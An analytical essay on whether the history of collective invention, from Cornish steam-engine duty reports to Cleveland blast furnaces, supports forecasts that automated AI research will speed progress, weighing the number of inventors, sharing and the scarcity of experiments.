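# What historical collective invention suggests about speedups from automated AI research

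## The question and the ideas it rests on

Automated AI research is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, including choosing the experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI companies already do some of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. They think fuller automation could compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion.

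One reason to expect such a speedup comes from history. In the nineteenth century, some British industries improved their machines quickly while competing firms told one another what worked through printed reports and engineering society meetings. AI systems can pass a file to a million others in moments, so perhaps they could do the same much faster. Whether the comparison holds depends on what made those industries improve quickly and whether AI research will have more of it.

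### The basic terms

A research agent is an AI model that carries out research steps by itself, using tools such as code and a computer cluster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

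Automated AI research covers more than that. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents received an open question, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel, and repeated the process. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the automation was partial. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines full automation much more strictly, counting only systems that could replace any research employee who works remotely.

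Compute is the computing power available to train AI models, run research agents and carry out experiments. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a chip running an agent is unavailable for experiments. The supervision project used about $18,000 worth of compute over 800 cumulative hours of work.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that gives better results from the same compute, or the same results from less. It is usually illustrated with AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's level fell about 3-fold a year. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold fall in training compute for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or only about 1.7-fold a year. At either rate, better methods work like extra chips, which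 a company can use to run more agents.

The economic historian Robert Allen introduced the term "collective invention" in *Collective invention* (1983) to describe technical progress made by competing firms that freely share the results of their designs. For example, an ironmaster might build a taller blast furnace than his neighbours have, find that it burns less fuel, and show them the figures. The next firm to build a furnace could then start from that height and go a little higher. Allen studied the iron industry of Cleveland, in the north of England. Nuvolari applied the term to the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001).

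### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for a speedup runs as follows.

1. Some technologies improved quickly because many inventors worked in close contact and shared their results.
2. AI companies will be able to run research agents in far greater numbers than they could ever hire researchers.
3. These agents can give one another their code, experiment logs and working context at once.
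4. Automated research should therefore move much faster than research by people.

Step 1 comes from historians of collective invention and, in a broader form, from scholars of cultural evolution such as Joseph Henrich, who treats whole societies as "collective brains". It holds only if contact and sharing caused the progress. An industry whose firms share results may also be growing, and a growing industry builds more machines and gets more chances to try something new. Selection may also bias the evidence, since historians are more likely to write about sharing where the technology went on to succeed.

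For step 2, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number a model generates while doing one researcher's day of work, about 500,000. The result is 20 million researcher-equivalents. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* had made a similar forecast. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, it predicted as many as 100 million human-equivalent researchers and a decade's progress in a single year.

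The calculation assumes that expert-level agents will cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. It measures the volume of work, which is not quite the same as the number of useful researchers. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing.

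Step 3 has good support, within limits. Trammell notes that new agents can start with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and identical contexts, and can then share code and logs without years of education. This assumes that what researchers need to pass on can be stored in a file. Human experts have a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and often cannot. An agent's trained skill is stored in its weights, so every copy has it. But unless the developer trains the model again, what one copy learns during a project reaches other copies mostly as text, code and logs, and some of it may be lost, as happens with people.

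Step 4 relies on the strongest assumptions. It holds if progress keeps responding to extra researchers even at unprecedented numbers, and if no other input runs short. Chan and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but it does not follow that ten times as many would speed progress up to the same degree, because people are already working on the best ideas and the most urgent jobs. Chan and colleagues also list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

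### Who has argued from history to AI

No one seems to have published the whole argument, from rival engineers to AI agents. Writers have supplied the pieces separately.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, working with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, has come closest to making this argument. *What fully automated firms will look like* starts from Henrich's idea of collective brains and the claim that, over thousands of years, population size has been the key input to how fast societies produce ideas. AI firms would then have the advantages of enormous populations and "perfect knowledge transfer". A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and a central model could absorb what every copy learned. The essay outlines steps 1 to 4, but its history is about whole societies and doesn't cover competing firms that published their results. Patel is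 only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers at Google, make the best-known historical case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in the journal Science. They reject the picture of a single machine mind improving itself. Every earlier leap in intelligence, they hold, came from a new kind of social grouping and not from better individual brains. Their evidence runs in order of time:

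- Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat.
- Human language made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", in which knowledge builds up over generations and nobody has to reconstruct all of it.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.
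- Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, turn out to stage something like a debate. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, with other colleagues, found this "society of thought" in the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When they deliberately strengthened the conversational pattern, they concluded that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems.

Only the evidence on reasoning models comes from an experiment, and it concerns several voices inside one model's text rather than separate agents exchanging results. The other cases unfolded over centuries or far longer. They may well show that intelligence is social, but they don't show how fast a technology improves when more minds work on it, and the essay has no industrial cases that might show this. Evans and colleagues do not forecast a rate either. By an "intelligence explosion" they mean a change in how minds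 combine, whereas Chan and colleagues mean years of progress in months. Their practical advice also conflicts with the simplest version of the argument, since Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into institutions for agents, with defined roles and built-in disagreement, as into the agents themselves.

Petter Holme, a network scientist, answered them within weeks in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). Holme writes that groups can be stupid as well as clever, and that the falling return on investment in academic science suggests collective intelligence does not really scale. Holme would prefer that people not argue from human society to AI at all, because AI may soon stop resembling it. The warning about analogy is fair, but the evidence from science is weaker than it looks, because returns would fall even if scientists cooperated perfectly,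 provided the remaining discoveries were harder to make.

Another historical comparison treats AI as a tool for human inventors. Matte Hartog and three co-authors used 1.6 million American patents to trace how invention moved into company laboratories in the early twentieth century, as teams organised by firms replaced teams built on family ties. According to Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), they suggest that AI collaboration tools could again make coordination easier and change how people organise collective invention.

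### More inventors, better sharing, more experiments

All of these writers tend not to distinguish three effects that can occur separately. Adding inventors means more minds looking for improvements, even if they never talk to each other. Better sharing lets each inventor learn sooner and more fully what the others have found, without changing the number of inventors. Running more experiments means building and testing more designs, each of which someone has to pay for.

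The British cases do not cleanly separate the effect of sharing results from the effect of building new plant. Cornish mine managers began to publish engine results in 1811, and the engines improved. But Alessandro Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, also ties the pace of improvement in Cornwall and Cleveland to the building of new plant, because each new engine or furnace was a chance to change the design. Crediting the whole gain to publication would therefore overstate what sharing alone can do.

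With AI agents, the three effects require very different amounts of resources. Once a company has one good agent, it needs only compute to run another copy, and copies can share files with almost no extra resources. Experiments still need compute, sometimes a lot of it. Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as mostly a matter of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run at once and how quickly it gets results. If that is right, automation makes inventors and sharing abundant but leaves experiments scarce, unless the agents also find ways to learn more from smaller tests.

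### Rival firms and copies of one model

The two settings differ most in who does the sharing. In Cleveland and Cornwall it was competitors, or engineers who moved between them, whereas the research agents of the near future may be copies of one model inside one company. In Allen's scheme, as Nuvolari sets it out, company research laboratories and collective invention are separate sources of new technology, and a laboratory full of AI agents would fall into the first category.

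Allen's puzzle was why a firm would give useful knowledge to its rivals, and it doesn't arise for copies that work for one owner. But relying on copies may also sacrifice valuable diversity. The engineers had different training, employers and hunches, so they tried different approaches. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists diversity as one of three factors that drive innovation, along with sociality and how accurately people pass knowledge on, and copying a model does not add diversity. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell adds that developers could eventually make their agents more varied than any human team, but that the copies currently share largely the same biases.

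Knowledge may flow less freely between companies than it did between the ironmasters. Patel expects that once firms can copy talent at will, their protection from competitors will come from their private knowledge and data. A laboratory would then have strong reason to publish very little, while letting its own agents share everything with each other.

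## How Cornish engineers shared steam-engine results, 1811 to the 1850s

Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, is the best-measured case of competing engineers sharing their results, because a monthly publication reported how well individual engines performed. The county had rich deposits of copper and tin, but its mines flooded, and the owners needed steam engines to pump them dry. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so an engine's fuel use could decide whether a deep mine made money.

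Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal. Duty figures are in the millions.

### Watt's patent

Thomas Newcomen introduced the first pumping engines in 1712. They filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so the steam condensed and air pressure drove the piston down. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted fuel. Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen such engines at Newcastle in 1769. That year James Watt patented the separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. Parliament later extended the patent to 1800.

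Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. According to Nuvolari, they charged a royalty of one-third of the money each engine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. The mine investors, known as adventurers, welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them. The largest payments fell due in winter, when the mines had the most water and were least productive.

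The patent also gave Boulton and Watt control over other people's engines, since it covered every engine with a separate condenser. Jonathan Hornblower had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but it could not perform at its best without Watt's condenser. Edward Bull built simplified Watt engines without permission, and Boulton and Watt sued. The courts upheld the patent in 1799, and the remaining users of "pirate" engines agreed to pay.

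Watt's engine was a large advance, but its duty then stopped rising. Pole reports an average of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793, and considerably less in a survey of 1798. Pole writes that Watt inspected one Cornish engine, pronounced it perfect and reportedly said that nobody could expect further improvement. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, concludes that Watt's patent did serious harm to innovation. That is probably right for the patent's later years, although Hornblower's finished engine only about matched a good Watt engine, so Cornwall's loss was the chance to develop a rival design.

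Efficiency did not recover when the patent expired. The adventurers were glad to stop paying royalties, but they neglected their engines for about a decade. When inspection began in 1811, one of the pumping engines at Dolcoath, a large copper mine, had a duty of 13 million, and two others had a duty of only 8 million each.

### How the engine reports worked

In 1811 a group of mine managers, called captains, arranged for a monthly report on Cornwall's pumping engines. They wanted to find the best practice quickly and to make the engineers compete. They chose Joel Lean, a respected captain, as the first reporter, and his family continued *Lean's Engine Reporter* for most of the century. The mines paid the reporter a small fee, and each captain decided whether to have an engine included.

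Nuvolari describes the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. The reporter fitted a counter to the engine to record its strokes. He locked it and kept the only key. The lock was a design by Joseph Bramah, who had offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Nobody won the prize until 1851.
2. He worked out the weight of water in the pumps from their dimensions.
3. He took the month's coal consumption from the mine's accounts.
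4. He calculated the duty and printed it beside the engineer's name.

The formula was:

Duty = (weight of water × length of pump stroke × number of strokes) ÷ bushels of coal

If an engine lifts 60,000 pounds of water 8 feet at each stroke and makes 250,000 strokes in a month, or nearly six a minute, it does 60,000 × 8 × 250,000 = 120 billion foot-pounds of work. If it burns 3,000 bushels of coal in that month, its duty is 120 billion ÷ 3,000, or 40 million foot-pounds per bushel. That would have made it one of the better engines in Cornwall in 1820.

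Each entry also gave the size of the cylinder, the load on the piston, the depth and diameter of the pumps, the strokes per minute and any remarks on unusual features. Readers could therefore see which engines did well and some of the ways they differed. The Reporter did not give the steam pressure until the late 1840s, and it never gave the point in the stroke at which the engineer shut off the steam. Engineers got those details by visiting one another's engines and talking.

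The readers were mainly mine investors, captains and engineers, but journals in London and Paris reprinted some of the results. At one large mine, the owners also measured duty every day and posted the figures at a fixed hour, and the engine-men waited to see them. Several mines paid a bonus, called "million-money", for duty above a set level.

The locked counter did not prevent all cheating. The easiest trick was to shorten the stroke, because the reporter calculated duty using the engine's standard stroke length. If the engine in the example really moved its pumps 7.5 feet instead of 8, its true duty would be 37.5 million. Independent experts checked doubtful or record-breaking engines in public trials that usually lasted a day or two.

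The reports also contained honest errors. Pumps did not always fill completely, and contemporaries who measured the water concluded that the reports overstated the amount pumped by 4% to 10%. One four-month test found that the counter overcounted strokes by about 2.5%. Coal was measured by the bushel, a unit of volume, and a bushel of Welsh coal weighed about 92 to 94 pounds instead of the usual 84, which made Cornish engines look better in comparisons with other regions. These errors could change the ranking of two close rivals, but they are too small to explain the improvement that followed.

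### What happened to duty

*Duty of Cornish pumping engines, in millions*

| Period | Average engine | Best engines | Main technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1811 to 1815 | About 20 | A little above 30 for a good Watt engine, above 40 for new designs | First high-pressure engines |
| 1821 | 28 | 47 | Stronger pumps and moving parts |
| Late 1820s | Rising | Above 60, then above 80 | Insulation |
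| Early 1840s | Above 50 | Above 100 | Earlier steam cut-off, larger boilers, many small refinements |
| Late 1840s and 1850s | Falling slowly | Falling | No lasting new design |

The figures for 1821 and the early 1840s come from Pole, and the rest come from Nuvolari, who took them from the Reporter. They cover only some of Cornwall's engines, the ones that mines chose to submit.

The main new idea was to use high-pressure steam "expansively". A Watt engine worked at no more than about 10 pounds per square inch, while the new engines worked at 30 to 50. The engineer shut off the steam soon after the piston began to move, and the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so each stroke needed less steam and coal. Watt had patented the principle in 1782, but at low pressure it saved very little. Watt had calculated a duty of 26 million for expansive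 working, but Lean, quoted in Grace's Guide, could find no record that any engine had achieved it.

Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built a single-cylinder high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812 and did not patent it. Arthur Woolf, who had returned to Cornwall from London, preferred to pass the steam through two cylinders in turn. His first Cornish engine did more than 50 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, but the two cylinders were hard to keep steam-tight and the cast-iron boilers tended to crack. In 1825 the mine owner John Taylor ordered one engine of each type for the same mine, and both reached about 42 million. The single-cylinder engine was cheaper to build and maintain, and it became the standard.

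Duty next jumped in the mid-1820s, when Samuel Grose insulated the steam pipes, cylinders and boilers of his engines. His best engines went above 60 million and then above 80 million. Woolf was competing with Grose for the highest duty, but he copied the method in 1827 while reinstalling one of the two engines from Taylor's test. That engine's duty then rose sharply.

During the 1830s engineers cut off the steam still earlier. An engine at the Fowey Consols mine reached 125 million in a short trial in 1835, though only one engine ever passed 100 million in the Reporter's monthly figures.

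The historian Donald Cardwell estimated how much of this came from high pressure alone. A perfect heat engine working between the temperatures at Fowey Consols would convert 31.5% of its heat into work, against 22.8% for one working at Watt's temperatures. That is a gain of about 40%, but the duty at Fowey Consols was more than four times that of the best Watt engine. Cardwell, and Nuvolari after him, attributed most of the difference to an accumulation of small improvements. This probably underestimates the effect of high pressure, because the calculation compares ideal engines. Watt's real engines made little use of expansion, and high pressure made expansion worthwhile.

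### Why competitors agreed to publish

Nuvolari's explanation begins with how Cornish mines raised money. Investors, known as adventurers, usually divided a mine into 64 easily transferable shares and often held shares in several mines. Someone with money in five mines gained if the best engine among them became the model for the other four. Better pumping also raised the value of Cornish ore in general.

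The engineers had a different motive. They worked independently of the mines and foundries, and captains hired them for one engine at a time, so a high published duty advertised their skill. Up to 1848, engineers whose best engine performed very well tended to have more engines in the Reporter, while a good average made no clear difference. This is partly because an engineer with twenty engines has more chances of a record than one with three. Still, it suggests that engineers built their reputations on single achievements, as machine learning researchers can on a public leaderboard.

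Engineers also had reason to pool their experience because no theory could predict how a new design would perform. Even Trevithick wrote in 1828 that something in the performance of the best engines "as yet has not been accounted for" (*Life of Richard Trevithick*). Engineers had to compare many working engines, more than any one engineer had. The Leans noticed from the printed figures that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to about 80 inches and then fell, which gave designers a size to aim for.

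Few of the engineers took out patents. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari counts British steam-engine patents by the inventor's address. Cornwall had 12 of the 128 granted between 1698 and 1812 (9.38%), counting Woolf's patents from London, and 9 of the 1,007 granted between 1813 and 1852 (0.89%). Nuvolari takes the drop as a sign that Cornish engineers had come to believe in putting their inventions in the public domain.

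Cornwall's share of patents fell because patenting boomed in the rest of the country while the number of Cornish patents hardly changed, even though Cornwall was then a leader in steam engineering. It is also hard to tell whether Cornish engineers avoided patents because they believed in openness or because they lacked customers for patented engines. Woolf tried to charge royalties on his two-cylinder engine, but most adventurers waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He did not patent an important new valve in 1823. When James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine in 1841, mines avoided it, even though the first one in Cornwall had the second-best duty in the Reporter. After their experience with Boulton and Watt, the adventurers were not willing to pay royalties, and an engineer who knew that had little reason to pay for a patent.

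### How much did publication contribute?

Nuvolari argues that sharing information markedly sped up progress. The timing fits, since duty was poor before 1811 and rose for about thirty years afterwards. But several other things changed at the same time, and we can't observe how Cornish engines would have developed without the Reporter.

The high price of coal explains why Cornish engineers worked on fuel efficiency rather than, say, smoother motion, but not why they improved it when they did. Coal had been expensive in Cornwall since the early eighteenth century, when, as Pole notes, coal brought by sea carried a heavy tax. It was still expensive between 1800 and 1811, when efficiency did not improve, and its price was falling when efficiency later rose. Coal cost even more in London, yet the city's waterworks did not install a high-pressure pumping engine until 1838.

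The new designs are a more serious rival explanation. Trevithick and Woolf brought high-pressure engines to the mines within a few years of the first report, and neither had learned the idea from it. Trevithick had patented a steam engine in 1802, and Woolf the two-cylinder engine in 1804. Without these inventions, the Reporter might have done little more than restore neglected Watt engines to their old performance. Publication probably mattered more once the new designs had arrived. The figures showed owners which designs worked and gave engineers a reason to copy a rival, as Woolf did with Grose's insulation. In the late 1810s and again around 1830, the best engines pulled ahead and the others then caught up.

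The published averages overstate how efficient Cornish engines were overall, because the Reporter covered a larger share of the big engines, which were more efficient. A survey in 1834 found 105 pumping engines in Cornwall. The Reporter covered 52% of them, including eight of the nine with cylinders of 80 to 90 inches but only 31% of those between 20 and 30 inches. But there is separate evidence that the improvement was real. John Lean, one of Joel's sons, reported that Dolcoath's coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, even though the mine was running more steam machinery by then. Lean had an interest in praising the reports, but John Taylor, who paid for the coal at several mines, also said that the savings in the accounts matched the printed duties.

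Bridget Howard, who has studied the Reporter's history, is more suspicious and argues that Woolf was behind its founding and used it to promote the two-cylinder engine. In 1827 Joel Lean's sons, Thomas and John, began to publish separate reports, and Howard suspects that they had quarrelled over favours to Woolf. Nuvolari compared the duty of the engines in John's report over the four months before and after the split, and found no large changes. This is weaker evidence against favouritism than it seems, because Woolf's best engine stayed in Thomas's report. The 1825 test is better evidence against Howard's view, because its published result ended the market for Woolf's design, which is hard to explain if Woolf controlled the reporter.

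Nuvolari divided the growth in average duty into the part from improving existing engines and the part from installing new ones. In each of the three seven-year periods between 1814 and 1835, new engines contributed more than twice as much as improvements to old ones. The method somewhat overstates the contribution of new engines, since it can count an engine that moved between mines as new. But a working mine could not stop its pumps for long, so engineers mostly tried new ideas on new engines. They had many opportunities because copper mining was expanding quickly.

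Nuvolari connects these effects through a model by the economist John Conlisk. Some new plants open in each period, and the productivity of each one is a random draw from a normal distribution. The average of that distribution equals the average of the *k* best plants already running. Productivity then grows faster under three conditions:

- the draws vary more, so that an exceptional plant is more likely
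- firms build more new plants
- *k* is smaller, which means that designers learn from the very best plants and not from a wider group

In this model, the Reporter made *k* smaller. A smaller *k* raises the starting point for the next engine, but has no effect unless somebody builds that engine. Nuvolari did not estimate *k* for Cornwall, so the model illustrates how publication could have worked but doesn't measure its contribution. At most, the evidence supports the claim that publication made each new engine more useful to the engineers who built the next one, during a boom that paid for many engines.

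### Why the gains stopped

By the early 1840s the single-cylinder engine was close to its practical limit. At around 50 pounds per square inch, the steam hit the piston so hard at the start of each stroke that it damaged the pumps and the engine. A local newspaper, the *West Briton*, argued that above a duty of 70 million, the wear and breakages outweighed the coal saved. Engineers gave up some efficiency for reliability. Sims's two-cylinder engine of 1841 was meant to reduce the shock to the piston, but it did not catch on.

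Average duty then fell. Nuvolari mainly blames poorer coal and sloping shafts, where engines lost more work to friction. The share of reported engines that pumped straight up fell from 71% in 1850 to 32% in 1860. Copper mining also declined from the late 1840s, so engineers had fewer new engines on which to try ideas.

The number of engines in the reports fell from 62 in April 1840 to 31 in 1850 and 22 in 1855. Pole had complained that some owners were leaving to save the small fee, and predicted that duty would fall as a result. Duty did fall, but the slump in mining could have caused both the departures and the fall. Trust in the reports was also declining. William West, one of the leading engineers, disputed the published figures and moved all his engines to a rival report, which lasted from 1847 to 1858.

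### Why other regions were slow to follow

Anyone in Manchester could read the Cornish figures, but most of Lancashire's cotton mills kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. The simplest reason is that their coal was cheap. A high-pressure engine cost more, mainly because of its boiler, so the mill had to save enough on fuel to cover the difference. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that around 1835 a mill would gain from switching only if coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and in the north it cost less.

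Mills also needed steady rotation to spin cotton, while a Cornish engine moved in a violent stroke followed by a slow return. Engineers could smooth the motion by using two cylinders, but they lost some of the fuel saving.

Nuvolari thinks these reasons no longer held by the early 1840s, citing an 1841 price list from Benjamin Hick, a Lancashire engine builder. Hick's two-cylinder engine cost about 18 shillings more a year per horsepower than the low-pressure one. It burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour instead of 14, which saved about 15 tons over 3,800 working hours. A mill would therefore save money with the two-cylinder engine if coal cost more than about 1.2 shillings a ton, and even the poorest coal cost more than that at the pit. By that reckoning, von Tunzelmann's figure for 1835 was probably too high as well, and some mill owners were slower to switch than they should have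 been.

Many engineers did not believe the reports. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to argue in a London engineering journal that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The Cornish average was already higher. A year later Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations" and put the true duty at about 30 million. Fear of explosions is a less convincing reason for the delay, since Cornwall recorded no boiler explosions between 1831 and 1850.

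London's waterworks did not need smooth rotation, but they still hesitated to adopt Cornish engines. Their engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, travelled to Cornwall to study the engines and found several practices that were not used in London. The managers agreed to install a Cornish engine in 1838 only on condition that it performed a duty of 90 million over twelve months, with a penalty if it failed. The printed tables had not been enough to persuade the managers, and they left out some of what Wicksteed learned in Cornwall.

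Other regions did not copy the Reporter successfully either. Several proposals for similar reports in the textile districts failed. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855 to inspect boilers, took the Cornish reports as its model. It let members see one another's results, but identified each firm only by a number unless the firm agreed to be named. Few engine users joined the association.

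## Cleveland's blast furnaces and Allen's theory of collective invention

Ironmasters in Cleveland, the iron district that Allen studied, shared their furnace results in conversation, in papers read to engineering societies and in technical journals, whereas the Cornish mines published their engine results in one monthly table. Allen's theory explains how competing firms can improve a technology while spending very little on research. It also implies a limit, since even firms that share every result get new results only by building new furnaces.

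### How the furnaces improved

A blast furnace is a tall stack. Workers load iron ore, coke and limestone at the top, and engines blow air in near the bottom. The coke burns, the hot gas rises through the ore and removes its oxygen, and molten iron collects below. Fuel was a major cost, so an ironmaster who used less of it per ton of iron had an advantage.

Taller furnaces and hotter blast air saved most of the fuel. In a taller furnace, the gas passes through more material before it escapes and gives up more of its heat on the way. Heating the air before blowing it in reduces the coke needed to reach the furnace's working temperature. Nuvolari, summarising Allen's findings for 1850 to 1875, writes that height and blast temperature both rose steadily in a long series of small steps, and that fuel use and production costs fell as a result.

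In Allen's description, which Nuvolari quotes, rival firms and "potential entrants" to the trade could learn the details when a new plant turned out to have lower costs. "The next firm constructing a new plant" then adopted the successful change and took it further. Progress therefore depended on firms that were about to build, so an ironmaster who heard the same paper but had no money for a furnace could not add to what he learned.

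The passage concerns plants that did well. Reports of failures would also have been useful, since they would have shown the next builder where to stop, but a firm had less reason to present a disappointing furnace to an engineering society. If firms kept quiet about their failures, firms in the district learned less from each furnace than the theory allows, and some probably repeated others' mistakes.

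### Why nobody could calculate the best design

Engineers in the 1850s had no settled theory of what happened inside a blast furnace. They worked out rules from existing furnaces and extended those rules a little. This was risky because the parts of the design affect one another. For example, a taller column of ore presses harder on the coke at the bottom, and if the coke crumbles, it blocks the gas. Whether it crumbles depends on the strength of the coke, the ore, the shape of the stack and the pressure of the air, so an engineer who knew that a 60-foot furnace worked could not deduce that a 70-foot one would.

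An ironmaster who needed a furnace could therefore order a taller, hotter one than anybody had yet tried and risk poor results, or copy the best design already proven. According to Nuvolari, Allen found examples of both. Nuvolari compares this to the choice early users of the Linux operating system had between experimental releases, which contained the latest features, and stable ones.

Because firms shared their results, each could avoid the risk of building a tall furnace by waiting for a neighbour to try it, but if every firm waited, none would learn anything. Cleveland seems to have avoided this for two reasons. Firms needed furnaces to make iron, so they could not wait indefinitely. They were also paying for a furnace anyway, so experimenting added only the risk that the bolder design would do worse than the safe one. A firm that built a furnace solely as an experiment would have needed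 a much larger reward.

### Why invention depended on investment

Nuvolari notes that Cleveland's iron producers devoted few resources to looking for new knowledge. Their experiments were a by-product of ordinary investment, so the number of experiments depended on how many furnaces firms decided to build.

Suppose a district has twenty firms and each builds one furnace every five years. The table shows how many trials take place over five years and how many each firm can learn from.

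| Situation | Trials in the district | Trials each firm sees |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm keeps its results secret | 20 | 1 |
| Every firm shares its results | 20 | 20 |
| Full sharing, and 100 more engineers study the results but build nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Full sharing, and a boom leads each firm to build twice | 40 | 40 |
| Full sharing, and a slump leads only half the firms to build | 10 | 10 |

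Sharing gives each firm twenty times as many results as before, but this gain comes only once. When every firm can already see every result, better communication and extra observers don't increase the number of trials. Extra observers may still make each trial more useful by noticing a pattern that others missed or suggesting a better design for the next furnace. But somebody still has to pay for each trial, just as somebody has to pay for the compute for each experiment in AI research.

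Seeing twenty times as many results speeds up progress by less than twenty times. Suppose that building and testing a furnace takes a year, that four firms build each year, and that no firm will go more than 2 feet above the tallest furnace that has already worked. A firm that builds once every five years and relies on its own experience gains 2 feet in that time. With sharing, the district can go up 2 feet every year, or 10 feet in five years, so progress is five times as fast. Doubling the number of furnaces built each year would let builders try more combinations of height, shape and temperature at the same time, but it would not raise the height any sooner, because they would still have to wait for the previous year's results.

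Those parallel trials also have diminishing returns. If the performance of new furnaces is normally distributed, the best of twenty will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of forty about 2.2. The second twenty furnaces therefore add only about 0.3 of a standard deviation, though they cost as much as the first twenty.

Allen's account implies that a district's rate of invention should rise and fall with its rate of building. Nuvolari sees that link in both Cleveland and Cornwall but does not quantify it. Invention can also increase building, because better furnaces make iron cheaper, which encourages firms to build more of them. Still, Cleveland probably could not have kept improving its furnaces at the same rate if firms had stopped building them, even if they had kept sharing information freely.

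A research laboratory can weaken the link if it has a budget to pay for experiments that have no other use, because it then doesn't have to wait for a boom in iron. Powell and Giannella (2010) write in *Collective Invention and Inventor Networks* that collective invention was relatively common in the industrial districts of the nineteenth century, until large corporate laboratories eclipsed it in the early and mid-twentieth century.

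### Why ironmasters told their rivals

Allen found it "extremely puzzling" that firms would give cost and design information to possible competitors. In a competitive industry, faster technical progress lowers the price of iron. A firm that helps everyone to improve therefore seems to be cutting its own income. According to von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Allen offered three possible answers:

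- Firms wanted to publicise their achievements, even if it cost them some profit.
- They could not have kept the information secret if they had tried.
- In some special conditions, releasing it was profitable.

The role of the furnace designers helps explain the first two. Like the Cornish engineers, they were independent consultants, and a published success brought them more work. They took what they had learned to the next client, whether or not the last one approved. A furnace's height was also hard to hide, though its fuel consumption, the figure a rival most needed, was easier to conceal.

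Cleveland was special because most of its ironmasters also owned local iron ore or had the right to mine it, and better furnaces made that ore more valuable. The improvements depended partly on the chemistry of Cleveland ore, so ironmasters in other regions could not easily copy them, and much of the benefit stayed in the district. Nuvolari concludes that owners cared more about the average performance of the district's furnaces than about any single furnace, because only the average could affect the price of ore. Similarly, companies that sell services for Linux have a reason to help improve Linux, which anyone can use for free.

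This explanation works best for an ironmaster who had ore to sell or lease, because his rivals were then his customers and he gained if they could afford to pay more. An ironmaster who smelted all his own ore would have benefited from a better furnace whether or not he told his neighbours about it, so he needed another motive for sharing the design, such as the hope that they would improve on it and tell him how. Nuvolari includes this motive in the explanation too. A firm that used the shared information to build a good furnace produced new information in return, but nothing obliged it to pass that on.

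### Von Hippel: rivals trade what they know

Von Hippel, who studies where innovations come from, doubts that the ironmasters were giving anything away. He suggests that they were trading.

Von Hippel's evidence comes from American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at the four largest of about 40 producers and at six others he picked at random. All ten firms said they routinely traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a rival's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

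The trade was informal. An engineer with a problem telephoned someone he had met at a conference, who considered whether the answer was vital to his firm and whether the caller was likely to be useful in future. If he helped, the caller owed him a favour. Nobody kept accounts, but managers cared about the balance. Chaparral, one of the largest producers, had a rule that plant visits "must be reciprocal".

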